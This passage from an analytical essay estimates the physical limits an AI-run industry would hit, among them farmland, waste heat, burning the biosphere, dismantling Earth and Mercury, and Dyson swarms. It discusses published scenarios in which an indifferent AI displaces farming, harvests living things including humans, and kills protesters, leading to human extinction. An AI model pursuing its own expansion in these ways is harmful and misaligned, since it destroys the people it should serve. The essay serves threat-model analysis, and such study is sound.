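An indifferent AI would have little reason to leave a field alone, because solar panels would collect far more energy from it than crops do. Schramski, Gattie and Brown (2015), in *Human domination of the biosphere*, estimate that photosynthesis stores about 2 × 10²¹ joules a year in new living matter. Spread over the planet, that is 0.12 watts per square metre, about one three-hundredth of what a solar panel delivers. Good cropland stores more than this average, but far less than 300 times as much.

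Which physical limit industry reaches first therefore depends on its energy source. An industry powered by solar panels on the ground would run out of land first. The dark panels would also warm the planet, but by the time energy use reached a few hundred times today's level, the farmland would already be gone. An industry powered by fusion would reach the heat limit first, because power stations need far less land. Today's nuclear plants deliver several hundred watts per square metre of site, at least ten times as much as solar panels, so a fusion industry could make the climate unlivable while most fields were still in use.

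### Starvation that nobody intended

*A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (Andrew Critch and Jacob Tsimerman, 2025) includes a story in which everyone dies this way although nobody set out to kill humanity. Critch, an AI researcher at Berkeley, and Tsimerman, a mathematician at the University of Toronto, define omnicide as the killing of all or almost all humans. They sort the possibilities by who intended it: states, other institutions, individuals, AI itself, or nobody.

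In the story for the last category, language models take over business correspondence in 2026, and humanoid robots become common from 2027. Many people come to regard their robots as friends. Some countries grant robots legal rights and later let AI systems stand for office. In 2030, robots join the workforce as legal persons and soon do almost all economically valuable work, so most production is for other robots. In region after region, covering farmland with solar panels and other infrastructure becomes more profitable than growing food. Pollution that is toxic to humans but harmless to machines rises in some places. Farming ends worldwide, and within a few years most of the remaining humans starve or die of other side effects of the machine economy.

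People notice all this and protest. Critch and Tsimerman assume that the protests fail because humans have already lost every means of making them count. As consumers and voters they are a minority, and only a tiny fraction of them still matter economically, as owners of robots. Moral appeals carry little political weight. When some people turn to violence, machines that are stronger, cleverer and far more numerous kill them "as pests". (Those killings are plainly deliberate, so the story is not quite free of intent, but the starvation that kills most people is a side effect.)

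The story shows how AI could come to control industry, the first premise of the argument about growth, without a coup or a single dominant AI. Humans hand over control gradually, through individual laws and purchases, so they have many chances to stop. For the story to come true, they would have to let machines vote and own property, and then fail to protect any farmland while humans were still a majority. Enough countries would have to make these mistakes, since a few that protected their farmland could keep many people alive.

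The story is weakest on the robots' motives. The robots are patient listeners who keep secrets and pledge to give their earnings to charity, but Critch and Tsimerman never explain why such machines would let billions of their friends starve, or what becomes of the charity. They offer the story as a possibility to guard against and attach no probability to it. Another weakness is that its dates are very early for so much building, because covering an area equal to the world's cropland would mean generating about 30 times present energy use.

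### Living things as fuel

Living matter also contains energy. Critch and Tsimerman describe another scenario, which they class as intentional killing by AI, in which AIs harvest the biosphere, including humans, for fuel and building material. Soares relies on the same possibility in *But why would the AI kill us?*, where he says that burning a square metre of biosphere yields about ten times as much energy as the sunlight that falls on it in a day. He warns that he is quoting from memory and has not done the calculation for years.

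Bar-On and colleagues estimate that all life on Earth contains about 550 billion tonnes of carbon, with an uncertainty of a factor of 1.7 either way. Schramski and colleagues use 35 billion joules per tonne of carbon, which is close to the heat from burning dry wood with the same carbon content. Together these give 1.9 × 10²² joules, or 38 million joules per square metre of the Earth's surface. Sunlight averaging 185 watts per square metre delivers 16 million joules per square metre a day, so living matter stores about 2.4 days' worth of sunlight.

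The whole stock is therefore worth about 2.4 days of sunlight, a quarter of Soares's figure. His figure is closer if he meant only land, where most living matter is. The 470 billion tonnes of carbon in living matter on land hold about seven days' worth of the sunlight that falls on land, and a dense rainforest may hold a month's worth of the sunlight that falls on it. These figures don't subtract the energy needed to boil the water out of fresh plants, which for green wood is about a seventh of the energy it holds.

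Soares's argument survives the correction, because he only needs the energy in living things to exceed the energy it takes to get it. That is surely true of forests, though probably not of the microbes deep below the ground and the sea floor, which make up about 15% of all living matter. But the correction shows how little an AI would gain. Burning everything alive would supply:

- present human energy use for 32 years
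- a hundred times present use for about four months
- as much energy as the sunlight the Earth intercepts in 31 hours
- as much energy as the Sun puts out in 50 millionths of a second

In his reply to Soares, Christiano calls the energy from harvesting the biosphere a rounding error compared with what an AI gains by industrialising without regard for the climate. He is right about a large industry. Thirty-two years of energy would be useful to an industry no bigger than today's, but it would have better fuels available. Schramski and colleagues estimate that recoverable fossil fuels hold up to twice the energy in living matter, and recoverable nuclear fuel about 25 times as much. Coal and uranium also lie in concentrated deposits, while an AI would have to gather plants from every continent.

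Human bodies would be even less useful as a source of energy or material. They contain 60 million tonnes of carbon, about one part in 9,000 of the carbon in all living things, and burning them all would meet the world economy's present energy use for 31 hours. Carbon is not scarce as a building material either, since the air holds more of it than all living things do, and the sea holds about 70 times as much as living things.

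Living things are more likely to disappear because industry takes over the land they live on. Schramski and colleagues estimate that humans have reduced the Earth's living matter by about 45% in the last 2,000 years, primarily by changing how they use land, such as by clearing forests. A commenter on Soares's post suggested that an AI might burn the biosphere for a short-term boost and then cover the land with solar panels. On average land, the panels would produce as much energy as the fire within about five weeks, and they would keep producing for decades.

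### Taking the planet apart

Ordinary mining needs less land than solar power. People now dig up roughly 75 billion tonnes of rock, sand, ore and fuel a year. Mining a thousand times as much from pits 500 metres deep would use up about 56,000 square kilometres a year, an area the size of Croatia. At that rate, the pits would take centuries to cover a tenth of the Earth's land, though the waste heaps would take up more land, and the dust and poisoned water would spread further still.

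However, an AI might eventually want the whole planet. Solar collectors, computers and interstellar probes all need matter, and the Earth contains about half of the rock and metal in the inner planets. Christiano also mentions that an AI might want to turn the Earth in particular into a giant data centre. Such an AI would still want the Earth even if rock were easier to obtain elsewhere.

Gravity sets the minimum price. To take a planet apart, one has to lift each layer away against the pull of everything still beneath it. The work gets easier as the planet shrinks. Adding up the layers gives the gravitational binding energy, which for a ball of uniform density is

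*U* = 3*GM*² / 5*R*

where *G* is the gravitational constant, *M* the planet's mass and *R* its radius. For the Earth this comes to 2.2 × 10³² joules. The real figure is about 2.5 × 10³², because the Earth is denser towards the centre. That is roughly a week of the Sun's entire output, or 42 million joules for each kilogram removed.

No industry confined to the Earth could supply enough energy to take the planet apart in a reasonable time. Even with all the sunlight that the Earth intercepts, and no losses, the work would take 47 million years. To finish in two years, an AI would need about 1% of the Sun's output. That is 200 billion times present human energy use, which would have to double 37 or 38 times to reach it. The AI would need huge numbers of collectors in space before it could begin in earnest.

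An AI could enclose the Sun with collectors built from other planets, without using the Earth's matter. Mercury has much weaker gravity than the Earth, and removing a kilogram of it takes on average about an eighth of the energy. Mercury, Venus and Mars together contain enough matter for a shell one metre thick with about 190 times the surface area of the Sun. One participant in the discussion under *But why would the AI kill us?* calculated only ten times.

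Dismantling the Earth at any useful speed would kill anyone still living on it long before the planet was gone. If only a tenth of the energy used to lift its material away ended up as heat in the Earth, the work would have to take about 65 million years to keep the heating below 24 watts per square metre, the level at which the climate models lose their temperate state.

Even at that late date, the planet's matter could still be valuable to an AI. By the time an AI could take the Earth apart, energy would be plentiful and nearby rock might be scarce. Leaving the Earth in place would then mean giving up about half of the matter in the inner planets, a far larger share than the one part in 2.2 billion of the Sun's light that falls on it.

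## What collectors around the Sun would do to the Earth

An AI industry with no use for the Earth's fields or rock could still kill everyone by collecting sunlight in space. Debate about this is mostly over whether an AI would leave a gap for light to reach the Earth. The collectors' waste heat gets less attention, although it is the harder problem for keeping the Earth livable.

### Building a swarm out of Mercury

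A Dyson swarm is a very large number of separate solar collectors orbiting the Sun. An industry that kept growing would need one because the Earth's fuel would run out. Fusing all the deuterium in the sea would release only as much energy as the Sun emits in about eleven hours. A swarm also gets rid of heat far more easily than a planet does. At Mercury's distance from the Sun, it could spread over an area more than 80 million times the Earth's surface and radiate heat into open space from the side facing away from the Sun.

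The idea is named after the physicist Freeman Dyson, who proposed it in 1960. According to Scientific American's *Revisiting the Dyson Sphere*, he reasoned that a civilisation that grew for 3,000 years would run short of energy and matter at home, and would then have a strong motive to rearrange Jupiter into a shell two or three metres thick around the Sun. Taking Jupiter apart would take as much energy as the Sun gives off in about 800 years. The *Dyson Sphere FAQ* says that the original proposal involved more than 100,000 separate objects in a layer about a million kilometres thick, and that science fiction writers later turned this into a solid shell.

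A solid shell would not work with known materials. It would not be in orbit, so only its own strength would keep it from collapsing towards the Sun. If it drifted off centre, no force would pull it back. Centauri Dreams' *Megastructures* (2025) notes that a swarm of separate collectors avoids these instabilities but needs active management. Without it, the collectors could collide or shade one another.

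The best-known construction plan comes from Armstrong and Sandberg (2013), in *Eternity in six hours*. They worked at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute and wanted to show how easily a civilisation could send probes to every galaxy within reach. The swarm is their power supply, and six hours of its output would be enough to launch the probes. They would build it from Mercury, which is close to the Sun and rich in iron. Large, light mirrors would concentrate sunlight on heat engines or solar cells, which would beam some of the power back to Mercury to launch more material. Their calculation assumes that:

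- the work starts with one square kilometre of solar panels on Mercury
- a third of the sunlight that the collectors catch becomes useful power
- a tenth of that power launches material, and the rest goes into processing or losses
- half of the planet's material is suitable for collectors
- each batch takes five years to process and put into orbit

Launching a kilogram from Mercury takes about nine million joules, and the design allows 3.92 kilograms of mirror per square metre. One square kilometre of collectors therefore supplies enough energy in five years to launch the material for about 700 more square kilometres. Repeating that growth about six times would produce a swarm with the area of a complete sphere. Armstrong and Sandberg calculate that dismantling Mercury would take 31 years and 85 days, and that most of its mass would leave in the last four years. Seen from the Earth, the Sun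 would hardly dim for about three decades, and then most of its light would disappear within a few years.

They call their method exploratory engineering, which means working out what known physics allows and engineers could plausibly achieve one day. Their plan depends on factories that build more factories without human labour. Other estimates of the pace are far lower. *Review and viability of a Dyson swarm* also proposes a swarm rather than a solid shell, but its swarm, based around Mars, would take up to fifty years to supply as much power as the world used in 2019, about one part in 20 trillion of the Sun's output.

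The blogger thequantummilkman, in *Disassembling Mercury at High Temperature*, points out a more specific flaw. Towards the end of the project, a large share of the Sun's power would be going to Mercury. If all of that power turned into heat there, the surface would have to reach about 97,000 K to radiate it away, but no known material stays solid much above 4,000 K. The AI would have to work more slowly to keep the launch equipment intact. If lifting the rock produced as much waste heat as useful work, dismantling the planet would take about 50 years at 4,000 K and about 850 years at 2,000 K. Even at 2,000 K, much of the rock and iron would melt.

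Lighter collectors would largely solve the problem of overheating Mercury. Armstrong and Sandberg describe mirrors that average half a millimetre of iron, but they expect the real ones to be a film about a thousandth of a millimetre thick on a network of struts. The film for the whole swarm would have about a thousandth of Mercury's mass, or a seventh of the asteroid belt's. Even if struts and waste rock made the load ten times heavier, an industry could launch it from Mercury in about 14 years without heating the surface above 2,000 K. Heat on Mercury therefore doesn't rule out building a swarm within decades, although self-copying factories might be much slower than the plan assumes.

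Another objection concerns how long it would take to recover the energy spent on dismantling Mercury. A complete swarm that turned a third of the sunlight into useful power would produce the minimum energy needed in about four hours. Popular Science's *Why Turning Mercury Into a Dyson Sphere to Harvest Solar Energy Is Not Worth It* reports a calculation by Alex Knapp of Forbes that it would take 174 years, which would be right for collectors delivering about a millionth of the Sun's output.

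### Taking the Sun apart

A swarm of collectors would leave the Sun burning, but a more ambitious project would take the Sun's matter as well as its light. Supporters consider it wasteful to let the Sun shine, because computers need matter, the Sun contains nearly all the mass within four light-years, and hydrogen burned today is unavailable later. Some supporters expect machines to convert at least half of the Sun within 10,000 years.

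Critics doubt that machines could take the Sun apart in 10,000 years. Gravity holds it together so strongly that separating all its matter would take as much energy as the Sun now gives off in 20 to 30 million years, even with the help of the heat already inside it. Finishing in 10,000 years would therefore take a few thousand times the Sun's present power. Supporters answer correctly that the Sun's own hydrogen could supply enough energy, since fusing a kilogram of it releases about 3,000 times the energy needed to lift a kilogram off the Sun's surface. But the machines would also have to get rid of their waste heat. If only a thousandth of the power they used escaped as heat evenly in all directions, the Earth would receive two or three times as much energy as it now gets from sunlight, on top of whatever the Sun still gave it.

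The Earth would also move. If half the Sun's mass were slowly carried beyond the Earth's orbit, the weaker gravity would let the Earth drift out to twice its present distance. Replacing the lost daylight would be comparatively easy. An ideal fusion lamp could match all the sunlight that now reaches the Earth by burning about 280 kilograms of hydrogen a second, compared with the roughly 600 million tonnes the Sun burns each second.

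Other critics say that most people would want to keep the real Sun, and that machines could take a thousandth of it, or start on other stars, without changing anything on Earth. These points matter if the industry respects human wishes. Either way, an AI would almost certainly have a swarm of collectors long before it could dismantle a star, so the swarm is the more urgent danger to the Earth.

### How large a gap the Earth needs

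A gap in the swarm looks extremely cheap. The Earth intercepts *R*²/4*d*² of the Sun's light, where *R* is the Earth's radius and *d* its distance from the Sun. If the Sun were a single point, the gap would take up the same share of a shell at any distance *r*. Light on its way to the Earth would cross the shell in a circle of radius *Rr*/*d*, so *r* cancels out:

π(*Rr*/*d*)² / 4π*r*² = *R*² / 4*d*² ≈ 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰

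At Mercury's distance, the opening would be just under 5,000 kilometres across. But the Sun is a wide disc, and people looking through so small a hole would see only about one thirty-thousandth of it. For full sunlight, the opening has to let through every line from any part of the Sun to any part of the Earth. If *R*ₛ is the Sun's radius, the opening must have a radius of

*R*ₛ(1 − *r*/*d*) + *Rr*/*d*

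At Mercury's distance from the Sun, the opening would have a radius of about 430,000 kilometres, more than the distance from the Earth to the Moon. It would take up one part in 73,000 of the shell's area.

Most of the light passing through the larger opening would miss the Earth. An AI could catch it with extra collectors further out, whose total area would be less than a thousandth of the swarm's. It would then give up only slightly more than one part in 2.2 billion of the Sun's light. That figure is therefore right for a swarm built in several layers, but a single layer would lose 30,000 times as much.

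The Earth's motion makes things harder. Over a year, the line from the Sun to the Earth sweeps through a full circle, so the opening has to follow it. The simplest alternative would be to leave a permanently empty band all the way round the Sun. Elementary geometry gives these shares for a single shell at Mercury's distance:

| Opening | Share of the shell if the Sun were a point | Share for the actual Sun |
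|---|---|---|
| Gap that follows the Earth | 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 1.4 × 10⁻⁵ |
| Permanently empty band | 4.3 × 10⁻⁵ | 7.4 × 10⁻³ |

An empty band wide enough to give the Earth full sunlight would take up 0.74% of the shell, about 16 million times the share usually quoted. Collectors further out could again recover most of the light, but this would require building another large structure.

Collectors in ordinary orbits couldn't leave such a band empty anyway. Every orbit around the Sun lies in a plane through the Sun's centre, so every collector crosses the plane of the Earth's orbit twice on each trip round. To stay out of the band, a collector would have to hover, held up against the Sun's gravity by the pressure of sunlight. Sunlight can hold up only material lighter than about 1.5 grams per square metre, and an iron film a thousandth of a millimetre thick weighs five times that.

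A cheaper method is for the collectors to turn edge-on when they come between the Sun and the Earth. At Mercury's distance, a collector in the plane of the Earth's orbit would be in the way for six or seven hours every 116 days. It would lose about a quarter of a percent of its output by turning, and collectors in tilted orbits would rarely need to turn. An AI could also time the orbits so that collectors avoid passing between the Sun and the Earth. A collector that circles the Sun in exactly a quarter of a year, at 0.4 times the Earth's distance, repeats the same positions relative to the Earth each year. If its orbit is tilted enough and it doesn't cross the line between the Sun and the Earth in the first year, it should keep missing that line with only small corrections.

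A swarm that can steer would give up little by leaving a gap for sunlight to reach the Earth. But a vast number of collectors would have to keep steering to maintain that gap for as long as anyone lived here.

### Whether the Earth would freeze or overheat

Soares writes that the biosphere would freeze if an AI enclosed the Sun. The sky would go dark, but the swarm of collectors might still keep the Earth from freezing. Nearly all the energy it collected would end up as waste heat, which it would have to radiate away to avoid melting. Dyson suggested that astronomers look for alien civilisations by searching for this infrared glow.

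If a complete swarm at Mercury's distance from the Sun radiated its heat evenly, its outer surface would settle at about 630 K (360 °C). As much power would flow outwards as before, so each square metre facing the swarm at the Earth's distance would still receive about 1,360 watts. Almost all of it would be infrared light with a wavelength of several thousandths of a millimetre, which plants cannot use because each photon carries too little energy to drive photosynthesis. The Earth would be dark but not frozen, and everyone who depended on crops would starve.

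The Earth's surface might end up cooler or hotter than it is now, and the simple formula for waste heat is not enough to work out which. The Earth reflects about 30% of sunlight but would absorb most of the infrared, so it would take in more heat than it does today. But water vapour and carbon dioxide would absorb much of that infrared high in the atmosphere, where it could escape back to space without warming the ground.

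The Earth would freeze if the swarm sent its heat in other directions, or if the AI put the energy to uses that don't soon return it as heat, such as taking planets apart. If a third of the Sun's output went to such uses, the Earth would receive two-thirds of its usual energy, as infrared, and the simple energy balance gives an average temperature of about −13 °C. Spreading ice would probably cool it further only if some visible light still arrived, because ice absorbs infrared well. If no heat arrived, the upper hundred metres of the ocean would cool by about 1 °C every two weeks at first, and the land much faster. Soares is therefore right that a complete swarm would end life as we know it, but freezing depends on an extra assumption about what happens to the heat.

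The LessWrong post *What percent of the sun would a Dyson Sphere cover?* describes a friendlier case, in which a "moderately 'nice'" AI leaves the Earth alone but turns the rest of the solar system into a Dyson sphere. If the AI also left a gap for sunlight, the Earth could overheat, because it would receive the usual sunlight through the gap and nearly the same power again as infrared from the collectors around it. Seen from the Earth, the collectors would fill a circle about 46 degrees across, with the Sun as a small bright disc in the middle.

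Averaged over the whole surface, the infrared would bring up to 340 watts per square metre. By the simple formula, the Earth would warm by 54 K if it absorbed the same share of infrared as it does of sunlight, and by 71 K if it absorbed all of it. Even the lower figure is far beyond what people could survive. It is also well past the point where the climate models of Goldblatt and colleagues lose their temperate state, at 24 watts per square metre of extra heat. A swarm inside the Earth's orbit that radiated evenly would reach 24 watts after collecting only about 7% of the Sun's output. (This is a rough figure, because infrared absorbed high in the air warms the ground less than heat released at the surface.)

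An AI that left a gap in the swarm for the Earth's sunlight, but did nothing about the swarm's heat, would therefore have to give up about 93% of the Sun's output to keep the Earth livable. The sunlight passing through the gap would be less than a billionth of that output. How much the AI would have to give up to spare the Earth depends almost entirely on how easily the swarm can send its heat elsewhere.

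### A swarm outside the Earth's orbit

*The photovoltaic Dyson sphere* (Peters, 2025) examines a different design, a sphere made of solar cells. Solar cells become less efficient as they heat up, which is a problem close to the Sun, so Peters gives them a black outer coating to shed heat. pv magazine reports that a complete sphere at the Earth's distance from the Sun would still run at about 400 K, with an efficiency limit of 25%. A larger sphere would be cooler but need more material.

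Peters concludes that only a sphere extending beyond the Earth's orbit could keep the solar cells cool enough and still let life survive on the Earth. The Earth would be inside the sphere, so the sphere would not need a gap for the Earth to receive its usual sunlight. But the sphere's inner face would also radiate heat, so the Earth would still warm and people would need some way to control the planet's temperature.

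In Peters's worked example, the collectors cover only 22% of a sphere at 2.13 times the Earth's distance from the Sun. They would take 1.3 × 10²³ kilograms of silicon, enough to make each one about as thick as an ordinary solar cell. They would deliver 4% of the Sun's power as electricity and warm the Earth by less than 3 K, which Peters compares with the current course of global warming. Universe Today's headline, *A Dyson Swarm Made of Solar Panels Would Make Earth Uninhabitable*, describes a complete sphere, not this partial one.

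The result depends on where the collectors radiate their heat. If those in the example radiated equally from both faces, they would add roughly 30 watts per square metre across the Earth's surface and, by the simple formula, warm it by 8 or 9 K. The black outer coating presumably explains much of the difference, because it lets more heat leave from the side facing away from the Earth. The machines that used the electricity would also give off heat, so they too would have to be placed where it would not reach the Earth.

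Peters told pv magazine that he approached the subject with some humour and found a project on this scale "absurd and comical". His calculation shows that the Earth could physically stay livable with a very large swarm around the Sun. But an AI indifferent to humans would have little reason to choose his design. A sphere at 2.13 times the Earth's distance from the Sun needs about 30 times the area of one at Mercury's distance, and his example delivers only about an eighth of the power in Armstrong and Sandberg's plan.

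### Keeping the heat away and the light on

An AI that wanted to use the Sun's full output and keep the Earth alive would have to limit how much of the swarm's infrared reached the Earth. It could do this by pointing the radiators away. Collectors north of the plane of the Earth's orbit could radiate northwards and those south of it southwards, so that only their insulated sides faced the Earth. The extra radiators might add noticeably to the swarm's mass, but the AI could keep nearly all of the power.

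A shield near the Earth would take far less material. It could sit about 1.5 million kilometres from the Earth towards the Sun, where the combined gravity of the Sun and the Earth would let it keep pace with the Earth. To block infrared from a complete swarm at Mercury's distance, it would need a radius of about 640,000 kilometres. That is about 100 times the Earth's radius, but the shield's area would be only about one 30,000th of the swarm's. It could be a ring with a hole in the middle for sunlight, or a film that reflects infrared and lets visible light through, as the coatings on some windows do. One shield would not be enough for a swarm outside the Earth's orbit, because the infrared would come from every direction.

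The AI could also close the gap and light the Earth with lamps. If the lamps were 50% efficient, replacing all the sunlight the Earth intercepts would use about one part in 370 million of the power from Armstrong and Sandberg's swarm. Crops need only part of that light, since much of sunlight is infrared. Mirrors that redirected sunlight would waste less energy than lamps. Lamps would be useful mainly if the swarm could not steer, or if the AI had begun to dismantle the Sun.

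All these remedies need upkeep. Collectors fail and drift, and one that no longer turned aside would shade the Earth each time it passed. Several failures could start a chain of collisions. A shield 1.5 million kilometres away would drift away within months without repeated corrections to its position, because the balance of forces there is unstable. Without the shield, a complete swarm that radiated evenly could warm the upper ocean by about 1 °C every ten days.

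## Which limit comes first, and whether industry would leave the Earth in time

An industry growing on the Earth would reach the limits on land and heat long before it could collect much of the Sun's light. The table gives all three in doublings from the world's present energy use, and shows how long those doublings would take at three speeds. A doubling every 25 years is slightly faster than the historical average of one every 29 years.

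| Stage | Multiple of present energy use | Doublings | Time if energy use doubles every 25 years | Every year | Every month |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solar panels cover a third of the land, or fusion heat warms the Earth by about 3 K | 100 | 7 | 170 years | 7 years | 7 months |
| Climate models lose their temperate state | 600 | 9 | 230 years | 9 years | 9 months |
| Severe heating, 11 K or more | 1,000 | 10 | 250 years | 10 years | 10 months |
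| A swarm collects 1% of the Sun's light | 200 billion | 37 or 38 | 940 years | 37 or 38 years | 3 years |
| A swarm collects half of the Sun's light | 10 trillion | 43 | 1,080 years | 43 years | 3.6 years |

If the swarm blocked 1% of the sunlight and sent its own heat elsewhere, the Earth would absorb about 2.4 watts per square metre less than now. That would not be a catastrophe, because it would roughly cancel the heating effect of the greenhouse gases humans have added. The swarm would become dangerous a few doublings later.

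The order in the table assumes that the industry grows only on Earth for its first ten doublings. If it moved to space after five, it would avoid the conflicts in the first three rows, and only the conflict over sunlight would remain.

Nachtrieb and Smith add a final limit, the speed of light, which ends exponential growth when an industry cannot reach new stars fast enough. By their formula, an industry that doubled every year would hit this limit almost as soon as it used all the Sun's output, because the nearest other star is more than four light-years away.

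### How far present AI is from the heat limit

The International Energy Agency estimates that data centres used about 485 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2025, for AI and other computing. That is an average of 55 billion watts, which is 0.3% of the world's energy use, or about 0.0001 watts per square metre of the Earth's surface.

Data centres' energy use would have to double about 18 times before they alone gave off 24 watts of heat per square metre, the level at which the climate models lose their temperate state. At the 15% yearly growth that Nachtrieb and Smith assume for AI, this would take between 80 and 90 years. They also project that AI will use as much electricity as the rest of the world combined by about 2050, although their growth rates put the date in the later 2050s. Even then, AI would give off only about 0.02 watts per square metre.

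The present growth of data centres therefore gives little reason to fear waste heat this century. The argument depends on much faster growth, in which machines build data centres as well as the mines, factories and power plants that supply them.

### The industrial explosion

Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar describe such growth in Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), which they call a rough research note. (Forethought is a research organisation that studies the arrival of very advanced AI.) They expect it to begin after AI has automated intellectual work, because physical tasks are more varied and data about them is expensive to collect. They divide it into three stages:

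1. AI directs human workers, for example by watching them through phone cameras and giving each one advice.
2. Robots replace human labour completely, including the labour of making robots. No single robot has to copy itself, because a network of factories does so collectively.
3. Very small machines build almost anything that physics allows. Small machines can copy themselves faster because they have more surface through which to take in material, relative to their size.

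The first stage gives a one-off gain. Davidson and Hadshar estimate that AI could make workers twice as productive and firms three times as productive, and that the manual workforce could double as office work lost its value. Together these would raise output twelvefold, which they round down to tenfold. If energy use rose by the same factor, this would use up more than three of the ten doublings before severe heating.

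In the second stage, they expect the number of robots to double in about a year at first, compared with six years for the most recent doubling of the world's robots. One of their two estimates is based on American manufacturers, which in 2022 produced about half as much value as their buildings and machines were worth. If all of that output went into new factories, manufacturing could double in about two years. Better management by AI might cut this to a year or less.

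Davidson and Hadshar trust their other estimate less. It is based on how soon a humanoid robot would pay for itself. A robot that does six times the work of an American labourer on $40,000 a year would earn $240,000 a year. If it costs $100,000 to make, it pays for itself in five months. But the price of a robot today covers only a small share of the cost of the factory that made it, and an industry doubling this fast would constantly have to build new factories. They therefore lengthen the estimate to one or two years, then shorten it to about a year because AI would also replace the engineers and managers whose pay is part of the robot's cost.

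### How much growth could accelerate

Robots become cheaper as factories make more of them, which lets the next generation multiply faster. Davidson and Hadshar guess from the history of other industries that the number of robots would double between one and five times before its growth rate doubled. Suppose it takes three doublings, and the first three take a year each. The next three would take six months each, the three after that three months each, and the tenth about six weeks. All ten would take 5.4 years, instead of ten years at a constant growth rate. Across their range, ten doublings would take between 2 and 7.5 years.

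Accelerating growth would also make the later limits arrive much sooner. If the doubling time kept shrinking until it reached a week, the swarm would collect 1% of the Sun's light less than a year after severe heating began on Earth. In practice the gap would be longer, because a flight to Mercury takes months and the industry could not double every week while its machines were on the way.

Fruit fly populations can double in days and rat populations in about six weeks, so Davidson and Hadshar take a doubling time of days or weeks as the fastest possible for machines that can rebuild a whole economy. Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026) reasonably objects that fruit flies prove something physical can double in days but are weak evidence about robots. The essay also criticizes people who predict Dyson swarms within a few years of advanced AI for rarely working out how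 hard a swarm would be to build.

One exception that Epoch AI mentions is the work of Damon Binder, a physicist by training. Binder (2026), in *The AI industrial explosion part 4 cheap power*, calculates how fast an energy system could reproduce. His main quantity is the energy payback time, the time a power source needs to generate the energy that went into making it. A solar panel that takes 100 megajoules to make and produces 10 megajoules a day pays itself back in ten days. If all the energy goes into more panels, the shortest possible doubling time is

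doubling time = payback time × ln 2

or about seven days for this panel. Today's silicon panels take around a year to pay back, so an industry that ran on them could not double in less than about eight months.

Binder then designs a system with a much shorter payback time. Its panels are plastic film weighing about 100 grams per square metre, which robots unroll on the ground and staple down. Each panel has to last only a year, because most equipment is new in an economy that doubles every few weeks. With batteries and 1,000 kilometres of power lines, the payback time is ten days. Once he includes the energy and time needed to build the factories, the system doubles in 16 days at best. Covering all land with his panels would generate about 6,000 trillion watts, more than 300 times present energy use. At one doubling every 16 days, solar power would grow from present energy use to that level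 in less than five months.

Nobody has built this system, and Binder designed it with help from an AI model. It relies on a type of solar cell that is not yet in large-scale use, and on a battery catalyst that researchers have tested for only hundreds of hours. Known reserves of iodine and caesium would run out after a few doublings, although iodine can also come from seawater and other designs might avoid caesium. Binder's result also applies only to the energy system. He thinks robots and computer chips, which need long supply chains, might limit growth more.

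His calculations for existing technology give slower growth. From American industrial statistics, he calculates that a fully automated economy could double in seven months at best, or in 17 months if it ran on today's solar panels. Before it could grow that fast, it would have to make more machine tools and power plants, which are a relatively small part of what today's economy produces. He estimates that energy production could not double in the first two years after full automation, that the first doubling might take about four years, and that the second would take half as long.

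### Whether such growth is likely

A robot can pay for itself much faster than an economy can double. In AI Frontiers' *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, Binder calculates that a $30,000 robot working around the clock in place of $30-an-hour labor would earn back its price in six weeks, which gives companies a strong reason to buy one. But the calculation depends on a human wage, which would fall once robots were plentiful, and it leaves out the mines and factories needed to make millions more robots.

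Binder defended his conclusions in an interview with Fin Moorhouse. According to the summary in Forethought's *How fast is post-AGI growth*, he gets roughly one doubling a year "even under conservative assumptions and heavy regulation". He also argues that competition makes it hard for anyone to hold back, and that raw materials would not stop growth. Someone who reposted Moorhouse's *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026) objected that Binder's analyses show that an industrial explosion is possible but give very little indication of how likely it is.

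That objection seems right. The calculations assume robots that can do every physical job, which do not exist. They also assume that the economy reinvests almost everything it makes, though people normally consume most of it. An AI in full control of industry might reinvest that much, but a human society with AI workers probably would not. Davidson and Hadshar accept that people might choose not to automate everything and that human bottlenecks could slow growth.

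Yearly doubling is therefore a reasonable assumption for an industry that an AI controls completely, while doubling every few weeks depends on equipment that hasn't been built. Faster doubling would give people less warning, but it wouldn't change the order in which the limits are reached, as long as growth stays on the Earth.

### Reasons to stay on the ground and reasons to leave

Sunlight is stronger and steadier in space. According to Forethought's *Will We Really Put Data Centers in Space?* (2026), a solar panel in an orbit that follows the line between day and night produces three to five times as much energy as the same panel at a good site on the ground. It also needs hardly any batteries and no protection from weather. A company in orbit avoids most local planning rules, and an industry far from the Earth can grow without heating the Earth's atmosphere.

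Equipment used in orbit must first be launched from Earth, where the mines, factories and ports are. Launching a kilogram costs about $1,500 today. Forethought estimates that solar power in orbit would cost the same as off-grid solar power on the ground if launch prices fell to $250 a kilogram, and that a whole data centre in orbit would cost the same as one on the ground at about $100 a kilogram. Reaching either price depends on Starship, the large reusable rocket SpaceX is developing. By early 2026, Starship had flown 11 times, but SpaceX had not yet reused the upper stage.

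Dollar costs might matter little to an AI that controlled all industry, but launches also use energy. A Starship burns about 4,500 tonnes of propellant, roughly a fifth of it methane, to lift 150 tonnes. That is around 330 megajoules of fuel energy per kilogram of cargo. Forethought's solar arrays weigh 8 to 18 kilograms per kilowatt of steady power, so they would take one to two months to generate as much energy as their launch fuel contained. Binder's entire ground-based system would take ten days to generate the energy used to build it.

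An AI that wanted to grow as fast as possible would therefore probably fill the land on Earth before expanding into space, unless it had much lighter equipment. A film as thin as Binder's could generate as much energy as its launch fuel contained in about a day, if it survived in orbit. But the machines that used the power and the radiators that cooled them would still be heavy.

### What the orbital computing plans show so far

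Several companies already plan to put AI computers in orbit. Google announced Project Suncatcher in November 2025. Its satellites would carry Google's own AI chips and fly in tight clusters, exchanging data by laser. Google tested one of the chips with a proton beam, and the chip survived about 20 times the radiation dose expected over five years in orbit.

In early 2026, SpaceX asked the US Federal Communications Commission for permission to operate up to a million data-centre satellites, about 50 times the number of satellites of all kinds now orbiting the Earth. Nachtrieb and Smith report that, in the application, SpaceX gave as one of its main reasons progress towards a Kardashev Type II civilisation, one that uses the whole output of its star. The smallest constellation that companies have proposed to the commission would have 20,000 satellites, according to Scientific American's *Should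 we build data centers in space?*

The hardware in orbit is far more modest. In 2025, the American company Starcloud launched a 60-kilogram test satellite with one Nvidia AI chip, and a Chinese project has 12 satellites that have run a language model.

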